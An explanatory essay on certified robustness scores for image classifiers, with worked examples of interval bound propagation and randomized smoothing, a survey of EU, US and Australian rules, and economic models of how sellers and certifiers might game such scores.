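# Certified robustness scores as competitive signals and the incentives they create

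## What a certified robustness score is

A certified robustness score measures how reliably a machine learning model keeps its correct answers when someone tampers with the input. An evaluator chooses a set of test inputs and specifies which changes an attacker may make to each. The score is the percentage of those inputs that the model answers correctly and for which a mathematical proof shows that none of the allowed changes can alter the answer.

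Researchers developed these scores to compare image classifiers, and most published evidence still comes from those classifiers and the software that checks them. A purchaser could also require a minimum score in a tender, a website could rank products by score, or a vendor could advertise one. There is little public evidence from actual purchases, so any judgement about what such uses would reward has to rely on how people compute the scores, how research groups behave when they compete on them, and the history of comparable ratings.

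### Adversarial examples and what attacks can establish

An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it while a person still sees what it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass as somebody else. Spam filters had the same weakness by 2004, and researchers have found it in neural networks for as long as they have looked for it.

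The natural way to measure the weakness is to attack the model. For each test image, a tester runs a search program that changes the pixels in whatever direction most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The standard program, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. The model's empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after the attacks.

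A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have missed a harmful change within the limit. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight. The network still classified the worst image found by 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts as an eight, but an exhaustive search within the same limit found an image that it classified as a two. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true share of robust images.

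It has often been much lower. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without certificates from one leading conference and found that seven relied on an effect that makes the search program miss adversarial examples that still exist. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks together against more than 50 published models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

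Even the choice of software library can change the measured robustness. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, rated attack programs by how close each comes to the best result of all known attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one well-known attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A vendor who tested with the weaker version would report higher robustness, possibly in good faith.

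### The set of permitted changes

Every robustness figure, whether measured with attacks or proved, assumes a threat model, which is the stated set of changes an attacker may make to an input. The usual choice is a ball around the original input x₀, meaning all inputs x whose distance from x₀ is at most some radius ε. Distance is measured with a norm, a rule for the size of a change, and most work uses one of two norms.

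The l∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. An l∞ ball of radius 2/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in an image at once, each by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an l2 limit, the attacker can make one large change or many small ones. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an l2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one pixel, about 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand.

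Radii in the l2 and l∞ norms are not directly comparable. A 224 by 224 colour image holds 150,528 values. Changing each value by 1/255, which nobody would notice, moves the image an l2 distance of about 1.5. That change lies inside the smallest l∞ ball anyone reports but outside an l2 ball of radius 1.0.

Some threats fit neither norm. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the attacker can paint anything inside a patch covering 2.4% of a picture of a traffic sign. For one network, retraining raised the share of test images with a proof against such patches from 4.8% to 60.0%. That figure does not measure robustness to faint noise spread over the whole sign, which needs a different proof.

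### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A certificate is a proof that a model's output stays the same for every input in a stated set around one input. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not extend to another photograph, so scores count certificates over a whole test set.

A verifier is software that looks for certificates. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the verifier's task as a minimisation. A classifier gives each class a numerical score and picks the class with the highest. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. The verifier has to decide whether the smallest margin in the ball is above zero for every rival. If it is, no permitted change to the input can alter the classifier's answer.

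A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to certify an input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certified anything would be sound, but completeness takes a lot of computation. Li et al. note that complete verification is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on all cases as networks grow. In practice, evaluators set a time limit and count any input not certified by then as a failure. Verifiers also contain bugs, and some have reported proofs of false statements.

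The certified radius of an input is the largest perturbation size for which the model's prediction on that input is proved stable. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r, so it never increases as r grows. The correctness condition is needed because a model that answers "cat" to every image has a perfectly stable output and would otherwise score 100%.

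If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the truth, and the two kinds of test close in on it from opposite sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both ends for this reason. The gap between them can be small or very large. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255. One network, trained to be provably robust, had a certified accuracy of 64.41% and withstood attack on 67.69% of images, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, which are about three points apart. Another, trained only to withstand PGD, withstood attack on 72.41% of images, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero because the verifier could not finish any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The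 second network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it, and a buyer who ranked by certified accuracy would put it last.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a single adversarial example cannot refute an empirical claim such as "90% robust accuracy", because that figure already allows for failures on 10% of inputs. A certificate, however, applies to a specific input and radius, so one counterexample inside that radius refutes it.

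### Interval bound propagation, by hand

One of the two main ways to compute a certificate is to pass the whole ball of permitted inputs through the network and bound the possible outputs. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of two units. Each unit forms a sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

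h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Let h₁ be the score for class A and h₂ the score for class B. At the input (0.5, 0.3), h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.2, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.6. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1. The inputs the attacker can reach form an l∞ ball around the original input.

The input x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ lies in [0.2, 0.4], so their sum lies in [0.6, 1.0]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high, giving 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, giving 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. ReLU changes neither interval because neither contains a negative number. Class A scores at least 0.6 and class B at most 0.4, so the certificate is a margin of at least 0.2 throughout the ball.

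If we repeat the steps with ε = 0.2, the inputs lie in [0.3, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.5]. Their sum lies in [0.4, 1.2] and their difference in [−0.2, 0.6], which ReLU cuts to [0, 0.6]. Class A scores at least 0.4 and class B at most 0.6, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.2 and the method returns no certificate.

Yet no adversarial example exists at that radius. The attacker must set x₁ to 0.3 to push class A down to 0.4, but to 0.7 to push class B up to 0.6, and no single input does both. Interval bounds are sound, but they are incomplete because they treat the two units as though each had its own copy of x₁, and so allow for combinations that cannot occur.

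A complete verifier fixes this by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. If x₁ is at least x₂, both units are active and the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.4. The margin is positive in both cases, so the certificate exists. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, and the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on such images had about 230,000 hidden units.

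Interval bounds certify this toy network at (0.5, 0.3) for any ε below 0.15, while case-splitting certifies the same network for any ε below 0.30. Real scores also depend on the verification method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists one published CIFAR-10 model with a certified accuracy of 51.35% under a fast incomplete method and 63.24% under complete verification.

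Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify, which is called certified training. Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so it can be done at every step of training. Gowal and colleagues included these bounds in the training loss. Interval bounds are usually loose, but they were tight on the resulting networks. Certified training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the network with 64.41% certified accuracy classified 78.82% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.27% for the same design with standard training.

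### Randomized smoothing

The other main route avoids looking inside the network. Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier by taking the majority vote of its predictions on noisy copies of the input. The noise is Gaussian: each value in the image receives a random shift from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier answers A, the winning class, on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

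R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

provided p_A is above one half. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on that curve with a share p of the probability below it. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. Among all classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the original cloud, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift loses the most votes for A. After the shift, it still returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 length of the shift. This probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the radius holds for a network of any size and design.

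Suppose σ is 0.5 and p_A is 0.99. Then R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a real network, so the evaluator counts votes and uses them to calculate a cautious lower limit. The certification budget is the number of samples, or the computing time, used to try to certify each input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. If the network classifies 99,000 of those copies as A, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 1.15. With only 100 copies and the same share of votes for A, the limit drops to about 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. More samples allow a larger radius, but each budget sets a ceiling. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) puts that ceiling at about 3.8σ for the usual budget, even when every copy votes the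 same way.

The noise level, σ, is another setting. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. Each figure comes from a classifier with a different σ, and the three classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images was 67%, 57% and 44%, respectively. A brochure that quoted the 67% beside the 12% would be misleading, because no single one of these classifiers achieved both.

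A smoothing certificate applies to the vote, so it protects a customer only if the delivered system also takes the vote. The certificate holds with a stated statistical confidence, whereas interval bounds are certain if the arithmetic is exact.

### What has to accompany the number

A score such as "Certified robust: 63%" has no meaning on its own. The rules of the annual competition between verifiers define even a single test case as a property, a network and a time limit together (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A score over many inputs has to specify more than those three things.

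| Item to state | Why the score depends on it |
|---|---|
| Data: the test set, the number of inputs and the way the evaluator picked them | Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images. At a score of 49%, chance in the draw alone accounts for about four points either way. |
| Norm, or another description of the permitted changes | An l∞ proof and an l2 proof cover different sets of altered images. |
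| Radius | Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows. |
| Verifier | Kaulen and colleagues list the same model at 51.35% and at 63.24%. |
| Certification budget: samples or seconds per input | With σ = 0.5 and 99% of votes for A, 100 samples certify a radius of 0.67 and 100,000 samples certify 1.15. |
| Confidence level | At the usual setting, each attempted smoothing certificate carries up to a 0.1% risk of error. Interval bounds carry no sampling risk. |
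| Exact model version, including any noise setting | The proof concerns one fixed function. Retraining or compressing the network produces another. |

The entry for data should also record whether the developers used the test set to choose their settings. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice seemingly common in certified training and clearly problematic. They repeated their own tuning on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, and at radius 2/255 every resulting trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy was worse than what tuning on the test set had produced. Each certificate in the inflated results was still valid, but the scores on those test images were too high to use as forecasts for new images.

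### Goodhart's law and the appeal of a proof

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for raising the measure. They find ways to raise it without advancing the goal, and these often take less effort than advancing the goal would.

A developer can raise empirical robust accuracy by making attacks fail, as seven of the nine defences from 2018 did, without necessarily making the model any safer. A certificate appears to prevent this. It does not depend on how hard anyone tried to break the model, a stronger attack cannot overturn it, and an outsider with access to the network can recheck it. If the verifier is sound, a model can gain a certificate only if the certified statement is true. NIST lists certified techniques and formal verification among the most promising responses to evasion attacks, but notes that they reduce accuracy and require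 extra computing time.

The exemption is narrower than it seems, because a proof guarantees that a statement is true but doesn't show who chose the statement or why. The score that reaches a buyer summarises thousands of such statements about particular inputs, and people decide which statements to try to prove and how to combine the results. Researchers have already drifted toward choices that favour the score, even with no customers involved. Sun and colleagues found that some smoothing methods raised the average certified radius, a popular summary figure, while getting worse on hard images.

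A seller can seek a higher score without stating a falsehood. It can choose a threat model and radius that favor the product, and it decides which test inputs to use, whether to report certified accuracy or an average radius, and which of many trained versions to show. It also chooses the verifier and the budget, and it can train the network to suit that verifier, though this lowers ordinary accuracy. The seller also decides how closely the system that customers run resembles the network in the proof.

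## How certified scores reach buyers and what they reward

A seller gains from those choices only if the resulting number helps it win a contract, satisfy a regulator or support an advertisement. So far, the main laws, standards and purchasing rules on AI in the European Union and the United States require neither a certified radius nor a minimum certified accuracy, and no known tender requires either. Most of the rules call for documentation and some call for tests. A seller could usually offer a proof as supporting evidence.

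### European law and its standards

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used in education, employment and law enforcement, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require them to declare robustness, so a buyer comparing two compliant products will find an accuracy figure for each but may find no robustness figure.

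The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

Lawyers and machine learning researchers use "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) shows that the Act uses the term for resistance to accidental faults and errors, and treats deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, as a matter of cybersecurity. A certificate against adversarial perturbations would therefore count mainly towards the cybersecurity duty, which requires measures against adversarial inputs only "where appropriate". A provider could meet that duty by detecting suspicious inputs instead of making the model robust.

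The Act sets no threshold for either duty. According to Nolte and colleagues, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the law accepts some remaining risk because nobody can anticipate every attack. They also think a provider could choose a metric that makes its model look more robust, because researchers often measure robustness as the loss of accuracy on altered inputs and the Act leaves the accuracy metric to the provider.

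In practice, Article 15 calls for measures and for documents that describe them. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns this duty into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. Such a checklist gives a seller no reason to raise a certified accuracy from 50% to 60%, because the answer is yes at either score.

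A numerical requirement could still come from harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general wording into technical specifications. Authorities presume that a system complies with the law if it meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards, the authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. If a listed standard set a minimum certified accuracy at a given radius, most providers would have a strong reason to reach it, even though using the standard is voluntary.

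No such standard exists yet. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies in charge of the work, aimed to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Work on the robustness standard started late. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list of the major projects published in Luxembourg in July, does not include a robustness standard. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the standard's starting date as 4 August 2026.

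The cybersecurity standard is further along. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has clauses on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. None of its headings mentions formal proof. The introduction says that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. It also allows a provider to use another measure when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies the change. The draft therefore calls for tests, while the Act itself calls for measures and documents. A certificate could support a provider's case under either the draft or the Act.

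### A standard for proofs

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its second part is an international standard for formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers, but it sets no score. The draft that national bodies voted on, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), distinguishes a statistical demonstration that a system keeps its performance from a proof, which requires formal analysis. The final text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), followed in August 2023, and its stated scope is how to select, apply and manage these methods. A further part on statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), was still a draft in February 2026.

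The 2022 draft allows evaluators to compare models by a "stability criterion", which establishes whether a network's output stays the same throughout a defined domain of inputs. Under the draft, the comparison is fair only if the task, the domain and the objective of the proof are the same for each network. Two vendors who chose different radii would not meet the requirement to use the same domain.

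The draft also applies the criterion to the whole domain and expressly excludes a set of examples such as a validation dataset. A vendor who cited the standard to support a certified accuracy of 63% would have followed a recognised method for each proof, but would not have shown that the product is stable across the conditions in which the customer will use it.

A buyer could already require the standard in a tender, but would still have to specify the norm, the radius and the minimum score, because the standard covers method and doesn't set any of these.

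### Government purchasing

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies. OMB's 2025 memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* aims for truthful and politically neutral output from large language models, and does not cover resistance to adversarial examples. It requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card, which is a summary document that often includes benchmark scores. They can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. All of this is documentation, though some of it reports tests that the vendor ran on its own product.

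The memo shows how a vendor's number can affect a sale. A footnote lets agencies use the disclosures to evaluate competing offers if the solicitation includes suitable evaluation factors. Under the memo, agencies should also mark the disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which helps them end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a failure. A certified accuracy on a model card could affect a purchasing decision in the same way, even if no rule mentions certified accuracy.

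OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights. Recomputing interval bounds requires the weights, so an agency without them would have to trust the vendor or an outside evaluator with access. Randomized smoothing is easier to check from outside, but the vendor would have to let the agency query the underlying classifier, usually 100,000 times per image.

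Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that companies can tune their systems to popular benchmarks even if those systems still have problems in real use, and that the government shouldn't leave testing to firms that profit from the result. OMB's newer memo lacks the requirement for independent evaluation included in its earlier one, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* reports that the earlier memo requires vendors to disclose how they test and to give agencies the access and time they need to run their own evaluations. The newer memo puts less pressure on agencies to run their own tests, but it complements the earlier memo rather than replacing it, so an agency that wants to run them can still cite the older rule.

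Defence buyers may become more demanding. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that addresses "adversarial tampering", among other risks. Congress left the technical content to the Pentagon and named no certified metric. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects the framework to extend a cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, and warns that contractors who accept such terms and fail to meet them risk prosecution for false claims.

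Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom issued in March 2026, gave two California agencies 120 days to develop certification criteria for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors must "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). Certification under this order means a signed account of policies and involves no robustness test or proof. A vendor that advertised a product as both "California certified" and "certified robust" would be using "certified" in two unrelated senses.

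Under *Statement 28* of the Australian government's guidance for AI systems, government agencies must try incorrect or harmful inputs, inject faults and run the system under extreme conditions for an extended period. The guidance only recommends ("should") adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to break the system's security.

### Advertising

Advertising law applies to any number a seller publishes, even if no regulator required it. US regulators expect a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and the evidence must match what a reasonable customer would take the claim to mean (Lustigman and Greenbaum, 2026). *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* describes the Federal Trade Commission's case against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the detector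 was about 53% accurate. The company settled and agreed not to make claims about the effectiveness of its AI products without competent and reliable evidence.

Under this law, vendors can support a claim with a proof or a test, depending on what they claim. Suppose a vendor has certificates for 63% of its test images at an l∞ radius of 2/255. If the brochure gives that figure with the norm, the radius and the test set, the certificates are excellent evidence. If the brochure calls the product "mathematically proven secure against attack", most customers will understand a much broader claim that the certificates don't support, and the vendor would have a false-advertising problem even though every proof was correct.

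A company that resells the product needs to check the vendor's claims before repeating them. Lustigman and Greenbaum advise companies to verify a supplier's statements before using them in marketing, and to keep a dated record of the evidence for each claim. Dates matter especially for certificates, because they lapse when the product is next updated.

No seller is known to have advertised a certified radius or certified accuracy. Lustigman and Greenbaum discuss cases about an AI detector, a marketing service, a refrigerator and a baby monitor. These cases cover only advertising that someone chose to challenge, so they are weak evidence about advertising in general, and a few vendors may well publish such numbers.

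### When buyers cannot see safety

There is no sales data on certified scores yet, but economists have studied the general problem for half a century, and their models give fairly specific predictions.

When buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones, the unsafe ones can drive the safe ones out of the market, as George Akerlof described in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose a safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to make, while an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30. If half the products on offer are safe, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 70. At that price the makers of safe products lose money and leave the market. Buyers then realise that only unsafe products remain and pay no more than 40.

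The safe seller and the buyer would both benefit from a credible way to show the difference. Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* analyzes when a costly action can provide one. In his model, employers can observe a worker's education but not their ability. Education reveals ability only if it costs able workers less than others, because otherwise everyone would acquire the same amount. In the simplest version, education only sorts workers and does not make them more productive.

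With the numbers above, a product sells for 100 if it has a good certified score and 40 if it doesn't. The maker of a safe product can spend up to 20 on the score before making a loss. The maker of an unsafe product earns 10 without the score and 70 minus the cost of the score with it, so it will go without only if the score costs it more than 60. If it could get the same score for 15, it would buy one too. Buyers would then learn nothing from the score, and the price would fall back to 70 or below.

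The condition holds fully for the narrow property in the certificate, because a sound verifier will not certify a vulnerable input, no matter how much anyone spends.

A high certified accuracy may not be a reliable sign that a product is safe overall. Developers usually have to give up some ordinary accuracy to achieve it. A seller whose customers care little about ordinary accuracy would lose little by doing so, even if its product handled everything outside the certificate badly. Differences in scores would then reflect sellers' willingness to give up accuracy as much as the safety of their products.

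A certified score differs from education in Spence's simplest model because the work that raises it can improve the product. A developer who trains for certificates usually gets a network that resists the input changes the certificate covers. Even if buyers could learn nothing from the score about the rest of the product, some of the money spent raising it would have bought protection.

### What sellers and certifiers choose to disclose

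Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers can lose by staying silent when they could disclose facts that buyers can verify. The seller with the best figure publishes it. Buyers then lower their estimate of the sellers who stayed silent, so the best of those publishes too. This continues until only the seller with the worst figure has nothing to gain by publishing.

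Certified scores have no single agreed radius, norm or budget across products, so a vendor can publish its certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 and omit the figure at 8/255. Buyers who don't know that vendors could report the larger radius won't hold the omission against the vendor. Requiring every seller to report the same list of radii would do more to expose weak products than letting sellers choose what to publish.

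An independent certifier could impose such a list, but it might not want to. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a single certifier that measures quality perfectly, never lies, charges sellers a fee, and decides in advance how much of the result to publish. He found that the certifier may earn the most by publishing almost nothing.

A certifier can charge sellers for an uninformative label. Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each seller knows its own product's value. The certifier publishes only that it has assessed a product. If every seller gets an assessment, buyers learn nothing from the label and pay 50, the average value, for any product that carries it. They assume a product without the label is worthless and pay nothing for it. So every seller, even one with a worthless product, will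 pay up to 50 for the label, and the certifier can charge them all almost that much.

If the certifier instead publishes each product's exact value, sellers of poor products have no reason to seek certification. The certifier then earns the most by charging a fee of 25. Sellers whose products are worth more than 50 pay it, and the others sell uncertified products at 25, the average value of those products. Since half the sellers pay, the certifier collects an average of 12.5 per seller in the market, a quarter of what it earned from the uninformative label.

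The result holds only if buyers assume the worst about any unlabelled product and the certifier has no rivals. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. He also found that, when some products have negative value to buyers, a single certifier will reveal only whether a product's value is negative. Quality is fixed in his model. If sellers could choose it, a label that everyone receives would give them no reason to spend anything on quality.

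A badge reading "certified robust" would tell buyers little about a neural network if most products could earn it at one small radius. Full disclosure would include certified accuracy at a range of radii, the verifier, the budget and the test set. A certifier that depended on fees from vendors would have a financial reason to prefer the badge, and could offer it without being dishonest or issuing a false proof. The history of credit ratings offers evidence on how much it matters who pays the rater.

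### Paying for one task among several

Even a fully disclosed and perfectly accurate score can cause harm if it measures only part of what the buyer wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Spending more time on one task makes it harder to work on another, so a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has less reason to encourage curiosity or creative thinking. Under some conditions the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the measured task is valuable and the measure is accurate.

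A vendor of AI systems is in a similar position. Suppose the safety benefit of its product is

3√c + 4√u

where c is the effort it spends on certified perturbations and u is the effort it spends on other failures, such as unusual weather or poisoned training data. The square roots mean that each additional unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The numbers are invented, and the greater weight on u reflects the fact that certificates usually cover a narrow set of changes.

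With 100 units of effort to spend, the vendor does the most good when the last unit is equally useful on both tasks. One more unit adds a benefit of 3/(2√c) on certified perturbations and 4/(2√u) on other failures. These are equal when u = 16c/9, so the best split is 36 units on certified perturbations and 64 on other failures, for a total benefit of 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

If customers pay only for c, the vendor will put all 100 units there. The benefit is then 3 × 10 + 4 × 0 = 30, which is 20 less than the best split gives. Customers who look only at the certified part will see it rise from 18 to 30 and miss the fall in the other part from 32 to 0.

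This loss is based on the assumption that the vendor would have spent 100 units on safety without the score. Many vendors might spend much less if customers can't observe the result. Suppose this one would have spent 25 units and divided them well, with 9 on certified perturbations and 16 on other failures. Its benefit would have been 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. If the score leads the vendor to spend 100 units, all on certified perturbations, the benefit rises to 30, so the customer is better off even though the vendor has abandoned all its other safety work.

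Both results follow because effort T gives a benefit of 5√T if the vendor divides it well but only 3√T if it all goes to c. The 100 units on c give a benefit of 30, the same as 36 units divided well. The score therefore helps if the vendor would otherwise have put in fewer than 36 units and does harm if it would have put in more. In general, a narrow score has to attract about 2.8 times the original effort to make up for the worse division.

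A certified score is therefore most likely to help where sellers neglect safety and to do damage where they already take it seriously. A buyer would need to estimate what sellers do when no one is scoring them, and there is little public evidence on that. An exact proof doesn't help with this estimate, and it could make matters worse if it leads buyers to give c more weight than they would give a rough test.

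The design of the reward also matters. The table compares the cases above with two alternatives for the vendor that originally spent 9 and 16.

| What happens | c | u | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of 100 units | 36 | 64 | 50 |
| Customers pay only for c, and the vendor spends 100 units | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| No score, and the vendor spends 25 units | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Customers pay for c but insist on 16 units of other work, and the vendor spends 100 units | 84 | 16 | 43.5 |
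| A tender requires c to reach 36, and the vendor keeps up its other work | 36 | 16 | 34 |

Requiring even a modest amount of other work raises the benefit from 30 to 43.5 for the same total effort. The customer cannot observe u directly, or it would pay for it, but it can demand evidence that the vendor has done some of the work. The documentation and testing rules in Europe, the United States and Australia are attempts to get that evidence. These rules measure quality badly, but they make it harder for a vendor to drop a whole category of work.

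The tender with a pass mark produces a benefit of 34 from 52 units of effort, which is more than the vendor achieves with 100 units when customers reward every increase in c. Once the vendor reaches the pass mark, it has no reason to move more effort into certificates. This result depends on new money. If the vendor took part of the increase from its other work instead, it would end with 36 units on certificates and 0 on other work, for a benefit of 18, and the customer would have been better off without the requirement.

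The formula also adds the two kinds of protection together, which suits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker who can choose between a certified weakness and an uncertified one will exploit the easier one. If safety equals the smaller of 3√c and 4√u instead of their sum, the neglectful vendor's safety starts at 9 and drops to 0 once customers pay only for certificates. On that assumption, the extra effort that certificates attract never makes up for abandoning the other work. A buyer worried mainly about a determined attacker should therefore not reward certified accuracy without also requiring tests of everything the certificate leaves out.

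## Choosing the threat model

A seller that picks its own threat model can pick one too small to matter in practice, or one so large that it includes inputs the model should answer differently. The verifier will return a correct proof either way, so a buyer has to examine the threat model separately from the proof.

### Converting a radius

Suppose two vendors both advertise a certified l2 radius of 0.5. One vendor's classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, which hold 3,072 values. The other's takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which hold 150,528 values. An attacker who shifts each of n values by the same amount t moves the image an l2 distance of t√n, so a radius of 0.5 covers a uniform shift of up to 0.5/√n. That is about 2.3/255 for the small image and 0.33/255 for the large one.

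Ordinary image files store values in whole steps of 1/255. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can shift every value in the small image by two steps. In the large image, the attacker can shift only about 16,000 values, or 11% of them, by one step.

| Image | Values | Uniform shift covered by an l2 radius of 0.5 | l2 radius needed to cover an l∞ radius of 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.22 |
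| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 0.43 |
| 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 1.2/255 | 0.87 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 3.04 |

The last column matters to a buyer who wants protection against faint noise over a whole large photograph. An l2 certificate gives that protection at 2/255 only if its radius is at least 3.04, and in the 2019 smoothing experiments on ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 3.0 was 12%. Converting the other way is worse, because an l∞ certificate at 2/255 covers an l2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008. Under any larger l2 limit, the attacker could put the whole change into a single value and exceed 2/255 there.

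Two products with the same l2 radius protect equally against changes to a single value in the image, whatever the image's size. They differ in how well they resist changes spread over the whole image.

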